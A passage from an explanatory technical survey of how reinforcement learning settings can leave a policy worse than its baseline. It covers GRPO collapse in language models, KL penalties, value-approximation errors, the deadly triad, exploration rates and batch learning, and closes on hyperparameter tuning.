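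Learning from old data avoids losing good examples but can cause a different instability. *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses learners that reuse a fixed set of recorded actions, some marked good and some bad. If the bad marks outweigh the good ones in total, no positive step size leads to a stable policy.

For example, suppose the data contain a single bad action, 0, and the policy is a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Each update pushes the mean away from 0 by an amount proportional to its current distance from 0. If the step size times the strength of the mark is 0.1, the mean grows by 10% per update and passes 100 after 49 updates. If the product is 0.01, this takes 463 updates, so a smaller step size delays the drift but doesn't stop it. The curvature bound doesn't help, because an update from old data with fixed marks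 is no longer a step along the gradient of J. This result assumes that the data and marks never change, and fresh data could stop the drift.

### Collapse in language models

Developers now widely use reinforcement learning to improve language models after initial training. Here, the starting model is the baseline policy, the text so far is the state, and the next piece of text is the action. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to each question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

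*A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026) describes models that clearly fell below their baseline. The models had 4 or 8 billion parameters and had already learned from examples to operate web pages. At low learning rates, GRPO barely changed them, and they got roughly 50% of tasks right and gave valid but wrong answers on 40%. At higher rates, some runs degraded until 63% of their output was invalid, and others collapsed to 98% invalid. An invalid output can't complete a task, so the collapsed models could have been right at most 2% of the time.

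The collapsed weights had moved less from the starting model than the degraded ones, so distance in parameter space was a poor guide to the damage. The evidence is limited because each test used only 55 tasks, and the collapse was statistically clear for models that read pages as text but not for those that saw marked screenshots. No learning rate produced a clear gain, so the choice of rate determined only whether the model stayed the same or collapsed.

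*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* also trained a 1-billion-parameter model with a better prompt, and that training did produce a gain. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, accuracy was 45.4% after 80 updates and still rising. At 10⁻⁵, it was 52.6% after 80 updates. At 3 × 10⁻⁵, it peaked at 47.8% after 30 updates and then fell to 37.2%. Tripling the best learning rate thus lowered final accuracy by 15 percentage points. Accuracy in that run fell below its own peak, but not necessarily below that of the starting model.

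The usable range of learning rates can be narrow. In *The Anatomy of the CTC Oracle Gap* (2026), further training at a learning rate of 10⁻⁷ left a speech recogniser's word error rate unchanged at 4.9%, while training at 10⁻⁶ made the recogniser collapse. None of the rates tested improved it. The paper's preferred explanation is sharp curvature around the starting weights, but a mismatch between the training and test speech is also possible.

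Many developers add a penalty proportional to the policy's KL divergence from the starting model, with a coefficient β that sets its strength. In the web-page study, runs with the penalty kept the starting model's behaviour and avoided collapse. For models trained from scratch, *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) instead penalised divergence from the most recent policy, with β = 0.04. Without this penalty, GRPO's error rose during training when rewards were sparse.

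Other results show a cost or little effect:

- *Kevin* (2025), which trained a model to write code for graphics processors, found that the reward stopped rising with β as low as 0.001. A tight cap on the size of the gradient kept training stable instead.
- *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) measured how often a model solved a problem at least once in eight attempts. With β = 0.3 the share was 21% on one type of task, against 82% for a method that rehearsed earlier solutions. On another type of task, the penalty did slightly better than rehearsal, 83% against 80%.
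- *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) removed the penalty from the training of a model with 1.7 billion parameters and saw only small changes. Accuracy under GRPO rose slightly.

The right β therefore depends on the task, so it is another hyperparameter to tune. The penalty can also fail when it is needed. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) considers a model that loses points for wrong answers and may decline to answer. If the model answers with probability p, the penalty's pull back towards the starting model has a factor of p(1 − p), which shrinks as p approaches 0. Suppose the starting model answers 99% of questions. By the paper's formula, the pull is about 1.15 when training has reduced this share to 50%, but only 0.011 when the share is 0.1%. The reward's pull also shrinks in this way, so a model that has almost stopped answering tends to stay that way.

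## How too coarse or too fine an approximation can make a policy worse

In Q-learning and related methods, an error in a value estimate can lead to a worse choice of action. A coarse function approximator can cause such errors by giving different situations the same estimate, while a fine one can cause them by leaving little data for each estimate.

### What a greedy step can lose

The value V(s) of state s under the baseline policy is the expected return from s onwards if the baseline makes every decision. Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s if the baseline, rather than the best possible policy, makes every later decision. In each state, a greedy policy takes the action with the highest estimated Q.

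*Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz et al., 2026) explains that if the estimates are exact, the greedy policy is at least as good as the baseline in every state. Taking one greedy action and then following the baseline does at least as well as following the baseline throughout, and continuing to act greedily does at least as well as returning to the baseline.

Now suppose that the learner knows the rewards and the transition probabilities but has only an estimate Ṽ(s) of the baseline's value, with an error of at most ε in any state. The greedy policy picks the action with the largest

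r(s, a) + γE[Ṽ(s′)],

where E is the average over the possible next states s′. The errors can make the chosen action look better than it is by at most γε, and the baseline's action look worse than it is by at most γε. Taking the greedy action once and then returning to the baseline therefore loses at most 2γε.

Let Δ be the largest loss, in any state, from following the greedy policy for good. It consists of at most 2γε from the present action, plus the loss from the next state onwards, which is at most Δ and counts only γ times as much. So

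Δ ≤ 2γε + γΔ, which gives Δ ≤ 2γε/(1 − γ).

*Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) gives this bound as a reason for the smaller, mixed steps of conservative policy iteration. The greedy policy can lose up to 18ε when γ = 0.9 and up to 198ε when γ = 0.99.

A very small problem can come close to the limit. Suppose a heat pump has two modes, A and B, and each hour the controller picks the mode for the next hour. Choosing A costs nothing and choosing B costs $1.97. The baseline always chooses A, so the true value of being in either mode is zero. The learner's estimates are −$1 for A and +$1 for B. With γ = 0.99, choosing B has an estimated value of −$1.97 + $0.99 = −$0.98, and choosing A has an estimated value of −$0.99. The greedy policy therefore chooses B every hour, and its discounted cost is $197. Errors of only one dollar per estimate lead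 to this loss because the policy repeats the $1.97 mistake indefinitely.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* proves a similar result for learners that estimate the optimal policy's values instead of the baseline's. If those estimates are within ε of the true values, the greedy policy's value is below the optimal policy's by at most the same 2γε/(1 − γ). The survey calls this bound "pessimistic but finite".

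Most algorithms don't stop after one greedy step. Approximate policy iteration estimates the value of the current policy, makes the policy greedy, estimates the value of the new policy, and so on. Each round can add a new loss of up to 2γε/(1 − γ), and a fraction γ of the old loss can remain. In the long run, the loss against the optimal policy can reach

2γε/(1 − γ)²,

which is 19,800ε at γ = 0.99. Scherrer and Lesner (2012), in *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, show that nobody can improve this bound without changing the algorithm. In their example, a closely related method starts with the correct values of the optimal policy. An error of at most ε in each round then leads it, after many rounds, to a policy that stays forever in a state with a penalty of almost 198ε per step. They also found a partial remedy, which is to run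 the policies from all the rounds in rotation rather than only the last one. This reduces the limit to 198ε.

These are worst cases, and typical losses are much smaller. But the bounds assume a known limit on the error in every state, which most practical algorithms can't provide.

### Cells that are too coarse

Suppose people occupy a building for 60% of the hours in a year. Each hour, a policy earns 1 if it heats the building when people are in it or leaves the heating off when the building is empty, and 0 otherwise. A baseline policy with an occupancy sensor always chooses correctly, so it earns 1 every hour.

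A learner whose approximator puts occupied and empty hours in the same cell has to treat them alike. If the actions in its log were chosen at random, heating earns 0.6 on average and no heating earns 0.4. The learner therefore always heats and earns 0.6, which is 40% less than the baseline. More data doesn't help, because it only makes the estimates of these averages more precise. Choosing between the two actions at random doesn't help either, because any mixture earns at most 0.6.

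If the log comes from the baseline itself, the learner can't detect the problem from the data. The baseline heated only in occupied hours, so heating and leaving the heating off both earned 1 every time, and the learner estimates a reward of 1 for each. Whichever action it picks, its policy will actually earn 0.6 or 0.4.

The approximator in the previous example could not represent the better policy. *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (Young and Sutton, 2020) shows that merging states can ruin a policy even when the approximator can represent the better one. In its example, an agent chooses once between a left path, which passes through states L1 and L2 and earns 0 in total, and a right path, which passes through R1 and R2 and earns 2. The approximator stores one shared value for L1 and R2, and another for R1 and L2. Neither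 path visits both states of a pair, so the approximator can store the values along either path exactly.

Suppose the baseline goes right. The true values are 2 at R1 and 3 at R2, because moving from R1 to R2 gives a reward of −1. Storing them also sets the value of L1 to 3. The left path now looks better than the right one, 3 against 2, so one round of learning replaces the best policy with the worst, which goes left and earns 0. On the left path, the true values are 0 at L1 and −1 at L2. Storing these sets R1 to −1, so the right path looks worse and the learner never returns to it.

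A small change to the rewards on the left path, which leaves its total at 0, makes L2 worth 1 instead of −1. The learner then switches paths in every round:

| True value of L2 | Policy in use | Estimate for going left | Estimate for going right | Next policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | right | 3 | 2 | left |
| −1 | left | 0 | −1 | left |
| 1 | right | 3 | 2 | left |
| 1 | left | 0 | 1 | right |

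This endless switching is called policy oscillation. In both versions, it happens because the learner makes its estimates accurate for the states its current policy visits, but chooses the next policy by comparing them with estimates for states it doesn't visit.

Gradual updates don't remove the problem. Young and Sutton ran Q-learning and two other algorithms 30 times each on these examples, with a step size of 0.05. When L2 was worth −1, all three consistently ended with the worse policy. Q-learning first moved towards the better policy and then suddenly got worse. When L2 was worth 1, Q-learning oscillated, and the other two algorithms settled on a random mixture of left and right. REINFORCE avoids this problem because it follows the gradient of the return itself. If its step size shrinks appropriately, the best policy that the approximator can represent remains a stable point.

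*Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration* (Gopalan and Thoppe, 2022) presents a mathematical framework that explains how Q-learning and Sarsa behave with linear approximators. Different runs of the same algorithm can end with different policies, possibly including the worst one. The parameters can also settle while the policy keeps switching, which researchers call chattering. This happens when the parameters settle on a boundary between two regions where different policies are greedy.

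When a learner oscillates between policies, an engineer who stops it gets whichever policy is current. *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) warns that none of the policies in the cycle is guaranteed to be good, and that there is often no way to check how far one falls short of the best policy. The survey adds that some ways of merging states avoid oscillation under special conditions.

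### Cells that are too fine

Finer cells would have solved the problem of the occupied building, but they also leave less data in each cell. Suppose that in every cell the baseline's action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, and an alternative gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.4. The log contains one sample of each action in each cell, and the learner picks the action with the higher average reward.

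The alternative's sample is higher when it paid 1 and the baseline's action paid 0, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The two samples are equal with probability 0.5. If the learner keeps the baseline's action in a tie, it switches wrongly in 20% of cells, and average performance falls from 0.5 to 0.48. If it breaks ties at random, it switches wrongly in 45% of cells, and average performance falls to 0.455.

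The learner predicts a 40% improvement over the baseline, but its policy is slightly worse. The higher of the two samples is 1 unless both are 0, so the estimated reward of the chosen actions averages 0.7. In the insulin study, choosing the highest of 27 noisy averages caused the same kind of mistake.

More data does help here. The learner switches wrongly in about 7% of cells with 100 samples of each action per cell, and in about 0.2% with 400. But the number of cells grows quickly with the number of measurements. Ten bands for each of four measurements, roughly what the Indiana heating controller received, make 10,000 cells. Collecting one sample of each of two actions in every cell takes at least 20,000 decisions, or 2.3 years at one decision an hour. With only 100 cells, the same number of decisions would provide 100 samples of each action per cell.

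The right granularity therefore depends on the amount of data and on how much neighbouring situations differ, which the engineer may know little about. Merging all 10,000 cells would be best in the earlier example because they are all alike, but merging just two was a serious mistake in the building. Overlapping coarse grids like Bastani's are a compromise, because they share data between similar situations without forcing their estimates to be equal.

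Another way to limit the harm from noise is to trust each estimate only as far as the data support it. Oren and colleagues propose a greedy step that multiplies the estimated advantage of each action by

τ²/(τ² + σ²),

where σ² is the variance of the error in that estimate and τ² describes how widely true advantages vary. If the two are equal, the factor halves the advantage. With much noisier data it leaves almost nothing, and the policy then barely moves from its current choice. This rule and its approximations improved average performance across several algorithms, including ones for board games and for learning from logs. It assumes that errors are unbiased, however, so it offers no protection against the bias of coarse cells.

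### Estimates built on other estimates

The errors described so far come from averaging the wrong data or too little of it. Q-learning adds another source of error because it bootstraps, which means it updates each estimate towards a target that contains another estimate. If the approximator also shares parameters between states, an update can change its own target.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) explains this problem with a two-state example that John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy published in 1997. State 1 leads to state 2, and every reward is zero, so the true value of both states is zero. The approximator has a single weight w, and estimates the value of state 1 as w and that of state 2 as 2w. Both estimates are therefore correct when w is 0.

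Suppose the learner updates only state 1. Its target is the discounted estimate for state 2, 2γw, so the update is

w ← w + α(2γw − w) = w[1 + α(2γ − 1)].

With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, each update multiplies w by 1.08. Raising w by 8% brings the estimate for state 1 closer to the old target, but it also raises the target by 8%, so the gap grows. After 100 updates, w is about 2,200 times its initial value. If w starts at 1, the estimate for state 2 reaches about 4,400, although the state's true value is zero, and a greedy policy would give up thousands of units of reward to get there.

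A smaller step size only delays the divergence, which occurs for any positive step size when γ is above 0.5. Data from state 2 would stop the growth, because updates there pull w back towards zero. A learner that follows the policy it is evaluating collects plenty of such data, but one that uses data from another policy, as is normal in batch reinforcement learning, may not have enough. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) works through a similar two-state case in which 99% of the logged data come from a state that the evaluated policy almost never occupies. The estimates again grow exponentially from any non-zero starting point.

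Researchers call the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and data from a different policy the "deadly triad". The best-known example, Leemon Baird's 1995 counterexample, has seven states, no rewards and eight weights, so the approximator can represent the correct values exactly. The weights still diverge if the learner updates all states equally often while it evaluates a policy that always moves to the same state. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this happens even with a linear approximator, and that the neural-network version of Q-learning has all three ingredients.

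Even a nearly perfect approximator can produce bad estimates. *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (2021) recounts an example by Zico Kolter in which two states have true values of 1 and 1.05. The approximator has a single weight, and the ratio it fixes between the two estimates is very slightly off. Some weight would fit both values almost exactly, but for certain mixtures of data, bootstrapping settles on estimates that are arbitrarily wrong. So the ε in the greedy-improvement bound can be huge even when some weight would make it tiny.

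Changing the approximator can make the estimates converge in some cases. Van Hasselt and colleagues added one adjustable parameter to the two-state example, and the estimates first grew and then converged to zero. *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (2023) found that neural networks converged on Baird's counterexample. A linear approximator also converged once the researchers normalised its inputs with LayerNorm, a standard technique.

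### Network size as a hyperparameter

A neural network's size limits how many distinctions it can make, even though it has no cells. The main size settings are width (units per layer) and depth (number of layers). Many algorithms also train several value networks, called critics, and combine their estimates. The number of critics also determines how noise enters the estimates, though it isn't strictly a form of granularity because each critic can have the same size.

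A neural network with too few hidden units can be too coarse, just as merged cells can. Young and Sutton adapted their left-or-right examples for a deep Q-network (DQN), which combines Q-learning with a neural network and reuses stored experience. They gave each state its own range of inputs, but arranged the ranges so that two hidden units could not separate all the states. With four units, the agent learned a good policy in each example, though very slowly in the hardest one. With two units, 23 of 30 runs on that example settled on the worse policy and the other seven oscillated.

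Young and Sutton argue that such a tiny network is relevant to modern systems because the environments where people want to use reinforcement learning will often be far too complex for any network to represent fully.

In practice, larger networks have often performed better despite less stable estimates. Van Hasselt and colleagues trained variants of DQN on 57 Atari games, with 336 combinations of settings and three runs of each. The rewards lay between −1 and 1 and γ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100 in magnitude, and they counted a run as unstable if any estimate did.

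No run diverged without bound, but 61% of runs with standard Q-learning were unstable, and estimates often passed a million before coming down again. Q-learning was unstable in 53% of runs with the smallest network and 67% with larger ones. The researchers had expected the reverse, because larger networks can behave more like a table with separate entries. Despite this instability, the two largest network sizes produced the best scores.

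Unrealistic estimates correlated with poor scores across all settings. Some runs with estimates around 1,000 still did reasonably well, presumably because the errors mostly preserved the ranking of the actions, which is all a greedy policy depends on.

Other settings affected stability more than network size did. Using the rewards from ten steps instead of one before relying on another estimate cut the share of unstable Q-learning runs from 94% to 21%. With double Q-learning, a variant that takes its targets from an older copy of the network and corrects for overestimation, about 10% of runs were unstable at every network size. So engineers need to consider the rest of the algorithm when choosing a network size.

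*The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) found that networks with more or wider layers also had more churn, which is rapid change in the greedy action across many states during learning. The paper argues that policy oscillation is unlikely to be the cause, because its networks were large enough to represent the values accurately. Churn doesn't necessarily lower performance, but it can make the policy behave differently from one update to the next.

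The number of critics can determine whether training works at all. Zhang, Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Robust-Ensemble Soft Actor-Critic (RE-SAC)*, varied it on two simulated robots, a four-legged "Ant" and a running "HalfCheetah". With two critics, training diverged on both robots until the computer could no longer represent the estimates as numbers. Training with five, ten or twenty critics did not diverge, and the average return on HalfCheetah was about 16,000 for each. On Ant, the average return rose from about 2,600 with five critics to 7,000 with twenty, but results varied so much between runs that this ranking is unreliable.

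Two critics can be enough. SAC and TD3, two standard algorithms that use two critics, learned both tasks in the same study and averaged more than 11,000 on Ant. The divergence therefore came from combining two critics with RE-SAC's other settings, and Zhang and colleagues don't present any number of critics as a general requirement.

Their other task, holding buses at stops to keep them evenly spaced, allows a comparison with a baseline policy. A simple hand-written rule holds a bus that is too close to the one ahead, for up to a minute. It scored −437,000 in one simulated day, where scores closer to zero are better. The learned policies averaged the following scores over two training runs each:

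| Number of critics | Average score |
|---|---|
| 2 | −443,000 |
| 5 | −557,000 |
| 10 | −446,000 |
| 20 | −441,000 |
| 40 | −496,000 |

The best learned policies roughly matched the rule, and those with five or forty critics scored lower. These differences may be partly luck, because there were only two runs per setting and one day for the rule. This is especially true for five critics, where the score varied by more than 100,000 between runs. A variant with ten critics and different penalty settings did much worse, scoring −863,000, slightly below the −841,000 for never holding a bus.

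The way the critics' estimates are combined also affects performance. Many algorithms use the lowest estimate to guard against overestimation, but the lowest of ten noisy estimates tends to be far too low. In a separate bus experiment with ten critics, using the lowest estimate underestimated returns by 673 on average. Using the mean overestimated them by only 16, and performance improved in all three runs.

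## How the exploration rate can make a policy worse

The exploration rate determines which data an agent collects. An agent that explores too much acts badly while it learns, and one that explores too little relies on estimates it has hardly checked.

Many learners explore with an ε-greedy rule. With probability 1 − ε the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value, and with probability ε it picks at random from all the actions, including that one. With four actions and ε = 0.1, it takes its preferred action 92.5% of the time and each of the others 2.5% of the time.

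### What exploration costs while it lasts

In a textbook example called cliff walking, an agent crosses a grid from a start square to a goal, with a cliff ten squares long between them. Each move earns a reward of −1. A step into the cliff earns −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The shortest route runs along the edge and takes 13 moves, while the route furthest from the cliff takes 17.

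Q-learning values each square as if the agent will choose the best action from then on, so it learns the route along the edge. Sarsa's updates use the action the agent actually takes next, even if it is random, so its estimates for the edge squares account for falls and it learns a longer route away from the edge. While both agents explore with ε = 0.1, Q-learning earns less reward than Sarsa, even though it has found the better path.

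On each of the ten squares beside the cliff, one of the four moves is fatal, so the agent steps off with probability 0.1/4 = 0.025. The chance of at least one fatal move in ten steps is

1 − 0.975¹⁰ ≈ 0.22.

The agent restarts after each fall, so it falls about 0.29 times per completed crossing and loses about 29 in reward. The longest detour adds only 4 moves. By this rough calculation, the detour is better whenever ε is above about 1.6%.

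Suppose the baseline policy walks the 17-move detour without any random moves. The policy that Q-learning found beats this baseline with exploration off, earning −13, but averages below −40 with exploration on. Users of an online learner experience the policy with the random moves, so for them it is worse than the baseline for as long as exploration lasts.

Reducing ε gradually to zero would let both algorithms settle on the edge route, but the agent still loses reward from falls while it learns. Some algorithms cap the total loss from exploration relative to the baseline.

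### What a learner misses when it explores too little

Pilling, Bähr and Wunderlich (2025), in *Stochastic Optimal Control of an Industrial Power-to-Heat System*, used Q-learning to run a simulated steam plant with a wind turbine and a heat store. They explain why an agent that always takes the apparently best action can learn badly. Its estimates contain errors, so it may rarely try the action that is really best, and its estimate for that action stays poor. Choosing every action equally often gives better estimates overall but spends few samples on the best action, so the ε-greedy rule compromises between the two approaches.

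Without exploration, an early mistake can be permanent. In the earlier example with one sample of each action, the baseline's action gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and the alternative did so with probability 0.4, and the samples favoured the alternative 20% of the time. In those cases, the baseline's action would have an average of 0 after its one failure. The alternative's average would drift down towards 0.4 but never reach 0, so a learner with ε = 0 would never return to the better action. With ε = 0.01, it would retry the baseline's action about once in 200 decisions. If the first retry succeeded, that action's average would rise to 0.5, probably above the alternative's, so recovery would typically take a few hundred decisions.

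A standard textbook test uses 2,000 random problems, each with ten options and 1,000 choices. The learner that never explored found the best option in about a third of the problems, and its average reward levelled off at about 1 per choice, out of a possible 1.55 or so. The learner that made a tenth of its choices at random (ε = 0.1) usually found the best option, but the random choices kept it from choosing that option more than 91% of the time. With ε = 0.01, the learner improved more slowly but would eventually have done better. The best exploration rate therefore depends on how long the learner will run. It also depends on how noisy the rewards are.

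Engineers often reduce ε over time to get the benefits of both high and low exploration rates, but then they have to tune the schedule too. Pilling and colleagues mention the simple schedule ε₀/k, where k is the iteration number. Starting from ε₀ = 1, a learner that makes one decision per iteration would take only about 14 random decisions in its first million. They add that storing and reusing early experience makes the choice of exploration rate less important.

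### When someone else chose the exploration rate

In batch learning, whoever collected the data set the exploration rate, and the learner can't change it. Operators of a working system have good reason to keep it low, because random actions cost money or reduce comfort. Their logs then contain little evidence about alternative actions.

Suppose a log contains 1,000 visits to a state with four actions, and the behaviour policy used ε = 0.01. Each non-preferred action has a probability of 0.0025 per visit, so the log contains 2.5 samples of it on average. The chance that at least one of the three non-preferred actions is missing from the log is 23%.

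Suppose also that each of these three actions is worse than the preferred one by 0.5, and that returns vary between samples with a standard deviation of 1. A mean taken over 2.5 samples has a standard error of about 0.63. If the errors are roughly normal, the chance that at least one of the three looks better than the preferred action is about one half. A greedy learner would then switch to the worse action and lose 0.5 on every visit.

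With ε = 0.1, the log would contain about 25 samples of each action, and the chance of a wrong switch would be about 2%. The extra exploration would have lowered reward by about 0.03 per visit during data collection, whereas the new policy learned without it loses about 0.26 per visit on average.

The learner can overestimate action values even if no single estimate is biased. *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses Jensen's inequality to show that the expected maximum of several noisy estimates is at least as high as the maximum of their true values. The noise can be far greater for actions that the data cover poorly, so maximising tends to select the overestimated ones. Bootstrapping then spreads the overestimates to well-covered actions.

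If an action has no samples, its estimate depends on the initial values or on what the approximator learned from other actions. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (van Remmerden, Bukhsh and Zhang, 2025) illustrates this with factory scheduling. The log contains a reward of −3 for assigning a job step to one machine and −5 for assigning it to another, but no trial of a third. The learner rates the third machine highest, although it is the worst of the three.

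An online learner would soon discover that it had overrated an action, because it would take the action and see the result. Underestimates are harder to correct, because the learner avoids underrated actions unless it explores. A batch learner can't correct either kind of error, because it collects no new experience.

### Learners that did worse than the policy that supplied their data

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, demonstrated the problem on a simulated one-legged robot. They trained an agent on three kinds of data:

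- a million steps from a learner that added large random noise to its actions
- the experience of another learner, as that learner collected it and trained on it too
- a million steps from an agent that was already fully trained

In all three cases, the new agent did significantly worse than the one that supplied the data. With expert data, the new agent soon took actions that the expert would not have taken, because it overestimated their value. Even data with large random noise did not prevent the problem. The robot's actions are continuous and have several dimensions, so no log can include them all.

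Atari games have only a few actions, but standard algorithms failed there too. In *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019) collected 10 million transitions in each of nine games from a partly trained behaviour policy, which used ε = 0.2 in about 80% of episodes and ε = 0.001 in the rest. They then trained three standard algorithms on these transitions. Even the best of the three generally scored below the behaviour policy, even though random moves lowered that policy's score. A method that considered only actions the behaviour policy was fairly likely to take did better than all three, but in most games it only matched the behaviour policy with its noise removed.

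Other researchers had reported good results for the same standard algorithms on Atari. Their log contained 50 million transitions from an agent's entire training history, so it came from many policies rather than one policy with random moves added.

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested the effect of the exploration rate more directly. They trained pairs of agents, identical in design but with different initial weights, on the same data in the same order. The "active" agent chose the actions, while the "passive" one only learned from the results. The passive agent generally failed to learn well from the data that were good enough for the active one. Across 57 games, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average.

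The passive agent's score, as a fraction of the active agent's, rose substantially when the active agent explored more and fell when it explored less. Making the game more random, by sometimes repeating the previous action, had little effect. This fits the coverage explanation, because that kind of randomness doesn't add new actions to the data. But a higher ε also made precise control harder for the active agent.

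In another version, the passive agent began as an exact copy of a trained agent, which served as its baseline. The researchers froze the original and trained the copy on data from the original's policy. The copy's performance still fell rapidly in all but the easiest games. Ostrovski and colleagues attribute this mainly to the neural network, which extrapolates wrongly to actions that are rare in the data. Bootstrapping made the overestimates larger, but removing the passive agent's own bootstrapped targets closed only a small part of the gap.

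More random data can help a lot in some problems. Van Remmerden and colleagues trained a cautious batch algorithm on factory schedules and found that coverage mattered more than the quality of the logged decisions. Training on random schedules produced better policies than training on schedules from stronger methods such as genetic algorithms. They attribute this to rewards that measure exactly how much each decision delays the finishing time, and to every schedule having the same number of steps, however bad the decisions are.

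In robotics and Atari, random data are usually the worst kind to learn from, because a random policy tends to fail early. Its log covers many actions in the first few states but few of the states a competent policy would reach. Raising ε can therefore improve coverage of actions while reducing coverage of useful states.

### Why a log with little exploration is hard to evaluate from

Low exploration also makes it harder to catch a bad policy before deployment by estimating its performance from the log. Importance sampling, one way to make this estimate, multiplies each logged return by the ratio of the logged actions' probability under the new policy to their probability under the behaviour policy.

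Suppose the new policy always takes an action that the behaviour policy took with probability 0.025. One such step gives a weight of 1/0.025 = 40, and three in a row give 40³ = 64,000. Only one logged episode in 64,000 would contain all three actions, and the rest would have a weight of zero.

With 1,000 logged episodes, there is a 98% chance that none matches the new policy, in which case the estimated performance is zero. If exactly one matches, the estimate is 64 times that episode's return. The estimates are right on average over many logs, but an engineer has only one log, and the estimate from it is almost certainly far from the truth.

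An estimate of zero can be misleading when rewards are costs, as they were for the heating controller in Indiana, because it then means a perfect policy with no costs. Rescaling the returns so that the worst possible return is zero avoids this mistake, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence.

Importance weights also grow when the new policy differs only in that it stops exploring. With ε = 0.1 and four actions, each preferred action has a weight of 1/0.925, or about 1.08. Over 100 decisions these weights multiply to about 2,400, and only about one episode in 2,400 follows the preferred actions throughout. The resulting noise in the estimates is one reason methods that put confidence bounds on reweighted returns can need so much data.

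The insulin study avoided large weights by design. It had one choice per day, and each candidate covered a quarter of the doctor's range, so a matching day had a weight of only 4.

Reweighting can't evaluate an action that the behaviour policy never took, because there is no logged outcome to reweight. More data from the same policy won't help. For example, logs from a thermostat kept at one setting contain no matching data for a policy that always chooses another. The same limit applies to learners that reweight their training data to resemble a new policy's experience. *Frictional Q-Learning* (2025) points out that this can't reconstruct combinations of state and action that are absent from the data.

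### Exploration noise in a robot policy

A policy that starts out good can also lose skills when it explores online. *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* (Yardımcı and Çoğurcu, 2026) studies a vision-language-action policy, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. The baseline is the starting policy, a 450-million-parameter network already trained by behaviour cloning, which means imitating demonstrations.

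The researchers trained it further with PPO on seven simulated tasks at once. They had left out three other tasks from the same benchmark because the starting policy almost never succeeded at them. The policy explores by adding random noise while it generates a movement, so the scale of the noise plays the role of ε. They compared three ways of setting it:

- a fixed scale of 0.25
- a scale between 0.10 and 0.24, set by a small network that learned alongside the policy
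- a controller that switched between four scales from 0.12 to 0.42, depending on how unfamiliar the situation was and how well the policy seemed likely to do in it

Each method had three training runs of 200 iterations, with 2,044 samples per iteration. Every 20 iterations, the researchers tested the policy on 210 episodes, 30 per task. The starting policy succeeded in 136 of 210 episodes (64.8%). They counted a task as lost if its success rate over the last five tests was below half its starting rate. They also tried two lower fixed scales in a few extra runs.

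| Exploration noise | Success rate in each run | Tasks lost in each run, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | 58.5%, 56.4%, 58.9% | 0, 0, 0 |
| Fixed at 0.25 | 31.6%, 47.2%, 51.0% | 4, 1, 0 |
| Learned | 31.7%, 16.9%, 26.2% | 4, 6, 5 |
| Fixed at 0.18 | 49.6% | 1 |
| Fixed at 0.15 | 55.9%, 46.3% | 0, 2 |

No variant beat the starting policy. The losses with learned noise, and in most runs with fixed noise, are too large to be measurement error. A single test of 210 episodes has a 95% margin of error of about 6.7 percentage points. When the researchers retested one set of weights four times, the scores had a standard deviation of 3.75 points. The controller's runs ended 5.9 to 8.4 points below the starting policy, which is close enough to the measurement error that its true loss could be small.

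The controller's advantage over the other methods is also less certain than it may appear from the table. It lost no tasks in three runs, while fixed noise lost at least one task in two of three runs. A standard test on these counts gives a p-value of 0.40. With three runs per method, even the largest possible difference would give a p-value of 0.10. On eight tasks from other benchmarks, the controller showed no clear advantage over fixed noise and did clearly worse on two.

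Average noise doesn't explain why some methods lost more tasks than others. The learned scale lost the most tasks but had the lowest average, about 0.23, compared with about 0.24 for the controller in the runs with logs and 0.25 for the fixed scale. The controller added more noise on tasks the starting policy did poorly and less on those it did well. This may have protected the policy's skills, but the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of changes in the noise over time. Lowering the fixed scale to 0.15 preserved every task in one run and lost two in another.

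The size of the updates also mattered. Storing the weights at low precision had rounded away many small changes. In a pilot with one run per method, the researchers kept a more precise copy of the weights at the same learning rate, so that small changes could add up. The success rate fell to 28.3% with the controller and 8.6% with fixed noise. The comparison was not fully controlled, but it suggests that a noise setting that does little harm with small updates can do much more harm with larger ones.

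## The case for tuning and testing, and what large tuning studies show

Engineers don't have to deploy a badly tuned policy. In many of the experiments described so far, some settings worked and others failed, and the researchers learned which by trying them. Engineers can also search over settings, start from good defaults, train in a simulator, release the new policy to a few users first, and restore the old one if it does worse. On this view, sensitivity to hyperparameters is an ordinary engineering problem, and solving it doesn't require the extra data that a formal guarantee can require, as in the 2017 insulin study.

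Testing can also catch faults that a guarantee would miss. A guarantee covers only the quantity the user specifies, but a person who tries out a policy may notice a problem nobody thought to measure.

### How hard tuning is

Worries about reproducibility led to the early evidence for this view. Henderson et al. (2018), Engstrom et al. (2020) and Andrychowicz et al. (2021) showed that small changes to an algorithm or its code could greatly change its results. Andrychowicz's team trained tens of thousands of agents, varying more than 50 implementation choices, and found that details such as how a policy is initialised could matter as much as the choice of algorithm.

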